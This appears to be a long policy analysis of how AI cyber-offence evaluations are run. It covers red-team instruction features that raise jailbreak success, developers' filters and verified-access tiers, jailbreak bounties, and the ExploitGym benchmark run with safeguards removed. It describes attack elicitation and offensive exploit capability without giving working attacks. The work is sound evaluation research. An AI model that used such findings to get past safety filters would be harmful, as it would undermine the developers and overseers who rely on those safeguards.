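Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each answer gave the attacker usable harmful help. The average success rates were as follows:

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |
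| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad risk / narrower risk / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Examples were associated with a success rate about 50% higher, and definitions with a rate about 20% lower. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. An adviser might add either to a study simply to make it clearer.

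Naming a specific harm raised the success rate of attacks seeking psychological harm but lowered it for the other two kinds. GLM-5.2, one of the stronger models, gave harmful help in 13.9 per cent of attacks that sought physical harm in general, but in only 5.3 per cent of those that named a particular one. Testing a model with direct requests about a well-guarded danger can therefore make it look safer than testing it with vaguer ones.

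The study is weak evidence about examples and definitions, because the researchers compared only five sets of instructions that already differed in these features, rather than adding or removing them experimentally. The sets with examples may have worked better for some other reason. Having thousands of attacks doesn't solve this, because they were all based on the same five texts. The comparison of broad and specific risks is sounder, since the researchers varied that on purpose.

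Instructions only partly determine whether attacks succeed. The features in the table explained only about 6 per cent of the variation, and adding the differences between target models, instruction sets and kinds of harm raised this to about 10 per cent. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. So an adviser who persuades a team to study a different danger can affect the headline figure nearly as much as the choice of model does. The main findings held when the researchers used the unnamed proprietary model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

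The experiment shows that reasonable people could write instructions for the same test and get noticeably different results. It doesn't show that sponsors bias research, because no company was advising the attackers, and it tested harmful answers in conversation, not attacks on networks. Still, an employee who gives honest advice may guide researchers towards the risks the company already worries about, or away from a test that would embarrass it. Since Anthropic has reasons to welcome both frightening and reassuring results, outsiders can't easily guess which results any bias would favour.

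### The danger of going without advice

Refusing all help from the developer also has a drawback, because poor elicitation makes a model look harmless. If Singer and colleagues had stopped after the unaided tests, a company security manager could have read their results as a reason not to worry about such attacks.

A developer's advice is most valuable for negative results, but readers also need to be most careful about it there. If a model takes files from a network after researchers receive advice, the logs will show the theft. The advice can't have given the model an ability it lacks, unless the prompt or tools contained the solution. A failure is harder to check because a bad prompt can produce the same outcome as a weak model. A developer that wanted a reassuring result wouldn't need to falsify anything, since it could recommend a plausible method that worked poorly.

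The exact prompt therefore matters. Singer and colleagues published their prompts and code, so another team can replace the expert's prompt with its own and see whether the result changes. This is much more useful than an assurance that Anthropic didn't control the findings. When instructions are too dangerous to publish, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing them in terms of their 13 features, so readers at least know whether testers had examples and which risks they looked for.

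A team that receives advice could also run the test twice, first with its own prompt and then with the sponsor's. If the sponsor's prompt does better, the difference is an estimate of how much the team would have underrated the model. If it does worse, the team should keep its own result and ask why. For the original ten networks, the extra runs would have cost at most $750 per model.

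## 2025 to 2026: blocked requests and verified access for security work

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* that a safeguard in OpenAI's public API kept its "o" models, the company's reasoning models at the time, out of their study of simulated networks. The team was based at Carnegie Mellon and had a co-author at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the main comparison therefore used GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, while for Anthropic and Google it used models that do.

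The safeguard wasn't obviously wrong, because the model was sending working attack commands and OpenAI's filters couldn't reliably detect that the target machines belonged to the researchers. OpenAI gave a simpler example of the same problem when it launched its verified access programme in February 2026. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from an engineer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them.

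Two layers of safeguards can block researchers' requests. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and developers also run classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can stop a request before the model finishes answering. Even with the classifiers turned off, the model may still refuse.

### What researchers ran into in 2026

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Anthropic's new safeguards were blocking their work in Claude Code, its programming agent. One tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If something earlier in a session had triggered the filter, even a harmless follow-up could fail, and the researcher had to start over. This probably happens because the program resends the whole session with each request, so the filter checks the triggering text again.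 A block near the end of a long run can waste everything the researcher has spent on it.

Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports that month about apparently harmless content that Anthropic's filters had flagged, according to SC Media. The flagged content included material for a cybersecurity lab and prompts in Russian. In at least one case, the filters did not apply an exemption that Anthropic had already approved, because the request came through the API. These reports are weak evidence of the error rate, since most people never report a blocked request and only Anthropic knows how many requests its filters handled.

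AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and received an exemption within three hours of applying. The newsletter supports the original block and suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks or credited vulnerabilities. A student on a first project would have little such work to show.

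Safeguards can also change which model a researcher is testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed some security and biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect some legitimate security work. A researcher who doesn't check which model produced each answer could publish results for Fable 5 that partly measure Opus 4.8.

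### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI responded by loosening the safeguards for people it had vetted. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme opened on 5 February 2026 with three routes, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole security team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the identity check required a photo of a government ID, which an outside firm, Persona, processed.

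An ID check confirms a person's identity but not their intent, and a criminal with a valid passport can pass it. It helps mainly by making misuse traceable to a named person, who can't then easily return under another account. OpenAI still monitored verified users and forbade them to create malware, test systems without authorisation or copy data out of a network. Researchers repeating the Carnegie Mellon study would therefore have had to persuade OpenAI that taking files from their own machines was acceptable.

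On 14 April, OpenAI added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, trained to refuse fewer requests for security work. The model could also help with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets a goal of reaching thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and argues that access should depend on objective checks because companies shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

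But OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, it named 17 organisations that had joined the programme. Eight were banks or investment firms, the rest were technology and security companies, and none was a university. OpenAI also gave the model to the US and British government AI institutes to test its abilities and safeguards. The list probably wasn't complete, and naming individual researchers would have brought OpenAI less publicity than naming Goldman Sachs. Still, OpenAI chose these early users itself, which is hard to reconcile with using objective checks to decide who gets access.

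### Daybreak Blue and Red

In May, OpenAI grouped its security products under the name Daybreak. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* describes three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to break into its systems. In August, OpenAI renamed the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and added a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to Red.

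Blue removes the classifiers that block security requests but leaves the model's own refusals in place. OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and level of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
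| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue is of almost no use for this kind of work. OpenAI's own test deliberately covers requests that Blue isn't meant for, so Blue may help much more with ordinary defence such as malware analysis. The figures measure only how often a model responds, not how good its work is. In another OpenAI test, where models had to find a vulnerability and write a good report on it, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short.

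By November 2026, OpenAI accepted Red applications only from organisations, though a few individuals have Red as an exception. Individuals can apply for Blue, but they must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so someone working alone can study those models' hacking skills only with the standard safeguards and can't easily tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

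Approved researchers can still get misleading results. Users have to turn on the looser safeguards for the workspace or project, and sometimes for each request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that omits one setting runs with standard safeguards, and an ordinary reply doesn't prove that the setting worked. OpenAI may also send a suspicious request to a fallback model. Before an expensive study, a team would be wise to run a few requests that the standard safeguards are known to block, and to record which model answered each one.

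Applicants have little recourse if OpenAI turns them down. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The service also isn't available in every region. OpenAI once discovered a fault in its own verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts, which could have cut off researchers in the middle of a study. It apologised and told those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

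### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, announced the same day, it gave selected organisations access to the model for defence. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

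Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. An equal split of the credits among about 50 organisations would give each around $2 million, 2,000 times the usual award from Anthropic's researcher access programme.

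Once their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At these prices, the hypothetical 100-step agent run that cost $32 earlier would cost about $266, and a study with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $133,000 on this model alone. A university group would have needed credits even if Anthropic had admitted it.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for deciding whose software to protect first, but it doesn't take into account whether an applicant could learn something new about the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)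 does list "safety testers" among the groups Anthropic planned to prioritise next. It also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools, and argues that wider release must wait for safeguards that no developer yet has.

The US government can also cut off access. In June, it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos urged the Trump administration to reverse the restrictions, arguing that they hurt defenders more than attackers. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by August. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on either model could not have prevented the interruption and probably would have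 had no warning.

### Results without the model

In August 2026, both companies found a way to serve more defenders without giving them the restricted models. OpenAI expanded a partner programme in which approved firms use Daybreak to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems. The clients receive the findings, but only the partners can use the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security company CrowdStrike. A Sophos executive said the arrangement helps organisations that can't run such models themselves. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* notes that the protections vary by contract.

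According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), direct access to the model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do this. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. It also created a $35 million credit fund for organisations that secure open-source software.

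A product that shows only successful findings works well for a hospital that wants to fix its software. But it is nearly useless for someone studying the model, because it doesn't allow most of what they need to do, which is to control the prompt, repeat the task, count the failures and read the record of what the model tried.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which at first gave approved users looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, it reorganised the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Individuals could now apply to use a Mythos model directly, six months after the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's rules for Daybreak produce a similar division by late 2026:

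| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, testing patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
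| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

Google was a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud service offers all three of Anthropic's tiers.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a government ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing reviews in late 2026. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government and moved the Glasswing members into that tier.

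Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, but its list of evidence for Red Team Access covers only in-house red teams, security firms and government teams. A university laboratory would presumably have to apply as an in-house red team and provide proof of the university's security programme, such as a security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A computer science professor may not have the authority to provide this. Published research counts as evidence of the team's skill, so a group with the support of its university's security office might succeed.

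The rules also don't clearly cover experiments on models. Approval for internal use includes work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting, and seems to include a simulated network in a university laboratory. But every tier forbids requests with "stated malicious intent". This may block researchers who tell the model to play a criminal, as some red-team instructions do, even though a real criminal would avoid the block by lying about their intent.

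Verified access also reduces researchers' privacy. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. Approval for Daybreak doesn't stop OpenAI from keeping data. A company could therefore see an unfinished study of its own model. There is no evidence that either company has used such records to interfere with research, but a team planning a critical paper has reason to assume that the company may know about it before publication.

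### Permission to test

Looser safeguards don't settle whether a researcher may publish an attack or test something that the terms of use forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of a lawsuit or a closed account discourages independent research. They proposed a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow disclosure rules, and a technical one that would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

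The technical promise is harder to keep, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or at least giving suspended users a transparent appeal. Either would reduce a company's power to choose researchers favourable to it. Several developers already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, but those protections didn't clearly cover jailbreaks and other research on a model's behaviour.

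The verification programmes adopted only part of this idea. They let approved researchers do work that would otherwise trigger the filters, but the companies do the vetting themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic publishes general reasons for rejecting an organisation, including doubts about its identity, its main business, and the risk that a government could force it to hand over access. OpenAI refuses to give details of its checks, which is further from the transparent appeal that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

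In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues addressed what happens after a researcher finds a problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and a shared way to send reports to every developer affected. Sharing reports matters because one jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and reporting it to only one may leave the other companies' customers exposed.

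### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules. It offers more limited permission, since the rules specify what people may test and which results qualify for payment. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. In 2026, it said it would quadruple payouts for critical findings but gave no exact sums, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. If the increase applies to the top reward, a researcher could earn $400,000. Almost nobody will win that much, but it is more than the entire cost of most of the studies described so far.

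OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, from 2026, covers harmful behaviour that isn't an ordinary security flaw, such as a browsing agent revealing a user's private information after a prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* explains that such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that rarely work, even though an attacker may need only one success.

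The public programme also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI accepts those through occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic has run an invitation-based bounty for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. It wanted ones that would help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies have good reason to restrict who sees such answers, but a researcher who discovers a jailbreak between campaigns can't count on being paid for it.

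Hacktron, a security company, reported flaws through OpenAI's security bounty and later became a partner. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zayne Zhang, announces that the company's researchers will look for weaknesses with OpenAI's engineers, mainly where OpenAI's systems connect to other companies' services, and will get wider access to models through Daybreak Red. His short statement doesn't give the terms, but it suggests that a record of useful bug reports can persuade a lab to provide access when an application form might not.

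Hacktron could qualify for Red because it is a company. It now works with OpenAI's staff to test OpenAI's systems, using OpenAI's models. That work is valuable, but a researcher with a similar relationship who wanted to publish an independent judgement of those models would need to disclose the relationship and might reasonably worry about losing it.

### Large firms and independent researchers

By June 2026, Axios was calling the two companies "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a security firm with access could offer services its competitors could not. Restricting access also lets the companies sell their most dangerous models while saying only responsible people use them.

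The companies' main defence is that misuse is real and growing. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the next six. The sample includes only cases with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic devised the risk scores itself, so the increase may not hold for attackers in general.

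A less prominent result from the same study supports identity checks better. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and whether someone used a chat window, the API or Claude Code didn't indicate how dangerous they were. If behaviour on the service reveals so little about users, it makes sense to check who they are. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this with American banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and can hold them liable for ignoring crime. But AI companies write their own rules, whereas the basic rules for banks are set by law. A person turned away by one bank can also try another, while someone who wants to study Claude has to satisfy Anthropic.

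The risk of misuse justifies a delay while the owners of critical software fix it, as well as identity checks and monitoring for stolen accounts. It's a much less convincing reason to exclude every individual from the tiers for offensive work. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access even if they have 20 recent credits in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, while a security firm can support its application with one.

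Anthropic could answer that a firm also provides background checks, managed computers and someone to hold responsible if an account is stolen. These are real protections that most people working alone can't match. A university or non-profit could also provide them by giving vetted researchers supervised machines on a closed network. This would be close to the independent vetting that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it would let researchers without a security firm's backing test the models that matter most.

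## May 2026: an exploitation benchmark built by universities with three labs

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Researchers at four academic institutions published it in May 2026 with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies arranged access to models with safeguards off, commented on the design and helped run some of the tests. Most outside researchers get only part of this help, and few publish as much detail about who did what.

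### Who did what

Nine of the 16 authors were academics from Arizona State University, UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. Three were from Google, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini, one of the two from Anthropic, also worked on the smart-contract study.

Like the Carnegie Mellon study, the project relied heavily on personal contacts. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller's adviser at the Max Planck Institute talked with researchers from Google and then, in early February, suggested testing models' exploitation skills. Schiller was already building a prototype when someone who had worked on CyberGym, Berkeley's earlier benchmark on analysing known flaws, gave a talk at the institute. The two groups found they were planning much the same study and worked on it together for about three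 months before the paper came out.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) states that the academics developed "the benchmark design and experimental methodology", while the companies gave feedback on the design, arranged access to their models and "assisted with running select experiments". This is much more informative than an ordinary acknowledgement, but "feedback" could mean anything from correcting a detail to proposing a different kind of task. Google's researchers may also have influenced the choice of subject before there was a design to comment on.

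### What the agents had to do

The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities, all of which the software's developers had already fixed:

- 520 in ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg, mostly from CyberGym;
- 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser;
- 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

For each one, an agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. The agent has two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that runs code an attacker should not be able to run.

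An agent must pass two checks to succeed. First, it must retrieve a secret string, or flag, that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. Then an AI judge reads the record of the attempt to see whether the agent used the assigned flaw. Real programs often have several flaws, and an agent that can't exploit the assigned one may find an easier one. Exploiting another flaw takes skill, but it doesn't help a defender judge how serious the assigned flaw is.

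For the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences in the target software, such as placing data at unpredictable memory addresses. They also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's verified access programmes to remove the filters that normally block exploitation requests. Each model had one attempt at each task. The researchers then turned the defences back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

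| Model | Flags captured | Solved with the assigned flaw | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks under the rule about the assigned flaw, but by only 16 if any captured flag counts. On the kernel tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider the strongest sign of advanced skill, GPT-5.5 solved 22 and Mythos Preview solved 12. The academics give sensible reasons for their rule and publish both counts, but a commercial rival commenting on the design would certainly have preferred one count over the other.

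With defences on, the models' successes fell from 369 to 69, of which 37 were in ordinary programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. Repeating only the solved tasks saved a lot of money, since GPT-5.5 needed 120 extra runs instead of 898. It probably also makes the defences look somewhat more effective than they are, because some of the repeat runs would have failed by chance even without them. Rerunning the same tasks with the defences off would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

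### Why the newer Claude Opus did worse

Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. In the logs, it often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. That conclusion may sometimes have been right, because the researchers don't have a known solution for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

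Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, while Opus 4.7 ran at a lower one because it tended to stop early. Opus 4.7's score of seven is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's models had become worse at hacking. Better elicitation, perhaps an instruction to keep trying, might have raised it.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, tried such instructions while testing models on 41 flaws in V8. In some runs, its software encouraged a model that was about to stop early to use its remaining turns. This coaching helped some models and hurt others. An adviser who knows a model well may be able to predict whether coaching will help it. Without that advice, a university team would have to pay for runs with and without coaching to find out.

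### The tests that Anthropic ran

The study's best result came from trials that Anthropic ran on its own model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on the Frontier Red Team's blog, that Anthropic ran the trials of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Two of the post's five authors, Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper.

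Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also had a CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for Claude Code. Both statements can be true if "prompt" means only the user's message. Someone who read only Anthropic's post would not know about the file. Measuring how much the file helped would require running the model again without it.

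For most models, two separate judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed each captured flag, and people settled any disagreements. For the trials that Anthropic ran, the Claude judge worked alone. When the researchers checked both judges against human reviewers, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw, while the GPT judge made no mistakes.

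This probably matters little. The Claude judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags. If it wrongly accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate as in the check, about 5 of the 157 successes should not have counted. Even if it accepted 20 per cent of unrelated exploits, only about 17 should not have counted, leaving Mythos Preview with 140, still ahead of GPT-5.5.

In the main test, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in two hours. Anthropic's two models also took a longer test with a six-hour limit, in which Mythos Preview had solved only 127 tasks after two hours and 204 after six, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the project. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 30 tasks. An agent that knows it has six hours may work less hurriedly, or the model may have been running on slower servers that day. A score of 127 would have put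 Mythos Preview almost level with GPT-5.5, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

### What a full run costs

Wang and colleagues estimate the average cost per task for every model except Mythos Preview. Multiplying by 898 gives the price of one attempt at everything:

| Model | Average cost per task | One pass over 898 tasks | Tasks that $1,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | $31,000 | 28 |
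| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | $22,800 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | $19,500 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | $8,100 | 110 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | $5,700 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | $3,100 | 294 |

All six together would cost about $90,000, 30 times what the Carnegie Mellon team spent on models. That team made five attempts at each task, and doing the same here would cost $155,000 for GPT-5.5 alone.

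The usual $1,000 award from OpenAI's or Anthropic's researcher access programme is therefore far too small to pay for a single pass with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's early cybersecurity grants averaged at most about $36,000, so one might have covered a pass and little else. An Anthropic fellow with $15,000 a month for computing would need about two months' budget for the same pass. A cheaper model isn't necessarily better value. GLM-5.1 cost about $1,430 per solved task, compared with about $260 for GPT-5.5.

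A group with less money could run a random sample of the tasks. A hundred tasks with GPT-5.5 would cost about $3,500 and give its success rate with a standard error of roughly 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to show that GPT-5.5 is far better than Opus 4.7, but not to distinguish it from Mythos Preview, which was four points ahead on the full set.

Researchers also need computers to run the agents on. GPT-5.5 took an average of 70 minutes per task, or about 1,045 hours for all 898. Each agent in the study used four processor cores, so a rented machine with 96 cores could run at most 24 at a time and would need nearly two days to finish. The account's rate limit would also have to allow 24 agents at once.

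Costs from ExploitBench help estimate the missing price. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that 122 runs of Mythos Preview cost about $36,400, or $299 each, while GPT-5.5 cost about $25 a run. At $299 a task, one pass over ExploitGym with Mythos Preview would cost about $270,000. If Mythos Preview instead cost 12 times as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, as it did on ExploitBench, the pass would cost about $370,000. These are rough guesses, because ExploitBench covers only browser flaws and limits its runs differently, but they suggest that Anthropic's help was worth more than all the other model use in the study combined.

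### Repeating the study

The academics packaged every task with its software and settings so other researchers can run it under the same conditions, although getting the same models in the same state is harder.

Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on to test GPT-5.5 without special access. The filters blocked 88 per cent of attempts before the agent had run any commands, and none of the other attempts got beyond exploring the target. A university without OpenAI's approval would record a score of zero for the model, whatever it could do. The test is much weaker evidence that the filters would stop a criminal, because the researchers used their ordinary prompts and didn't try to get around them.

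Even with the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, so their scores may slightly understate their abilities. GLM-5.1 belongs to a Chinese family of models with public weights. It is the only model in the study that no company can withdraw or put behind new filters, but it had the lowest score.

Outsiders have the least chance of repeating the Mythos Preview result. The paper lists exact versions of the GPT models but none for Mythos Preview, so someone who gets access later can't be sure of testing the same model. A team approved for Mythos models could still rerun 50 randomly chosen tasks for perhaps $15,000 to $21,000, but this would reveal only a large error in Anthropic's runs.

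ExploitBench provides some independent support, because Mythos Preview also came first there and GPT-5.5 second. Lee and Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University (Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd) kept V8's standard defences on and gave the agents the patch for each flaw. In the main runs, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program on 18 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in those runs, but GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own programming agent.

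Anthropic also ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) quotes Brumley calling it "the first independent benchmark" of its kind. Anthropic then gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee, an experienced browser security researcher, read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one. This is a good arrangement when a company won't hand over a model, particularly since ExploitBench's automatic checks need no AI judge. But Anthropic still controlled the runs, so two studies with the same winner are weaker confirmation than if someone else had run Mythos Preview in one of them.

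Lee and Brumley also criticise ExploitGym's two-hour limit, because a model on slow servers gets fewer turns. They point out that the average number of turns varied about eightfold between models, but most of that spread comes from Opus 4.7, which took few turns because it gave up, not because it was slow. Measured in calls per minute, the fastest model (GPT-5.5) was about 2.6 times as fast as the slowest (GLM-5.1). Mythos Preview made about half as many calls per minute as GPT-5.5, so the limit may well have reduced its successes. Lee and Brumley's own limit of 300 turns avoids this problem, but it counts a turn with long thinking the same as a quick one.

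### What three rivals can and can't check

Including three competitors as co-authors gives some protection against bias. Each company had a reason to object to tasks or scoring that favoured another, and none could easily have kept its own poor results out. Google had more co-authors than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 12 tasks. Anthropic staff co-authored the paper even though one of the company's newer models did worse than its predecessor.

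The protection doesn't cover how each company ran its own model. OpenAI's co-authors could ask about the Mythos Preview trials but had no obvious way to repeat them, and Google's co-authors couldn't repeat them through this project either.

It also does little when the companies' interests align. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their strongest hacking models and sell security products that use them. Both companies benefit from evidence that such models are powerful and that filters work. Berkeley RDI's summary recommends structured access and safety filters, which the companies already provide. The recommendation is a reasonable response to the results, but none of the corporate co-authors had a commercial reason to argue against it.

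The academics have their own reason to be tactful, because they will need the companies again when the next models are released. Cheng and colleagues invite others who build cyber evaluations to contact Anthropic through its External Researcher Access Program. The programme's usual award would pay for 45 tasks with Opus 4.6. A benchmark of ExploitGym's size would need one of the rare larger awards, which Anthropic grants at its discretion.

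### How the companies have used it since

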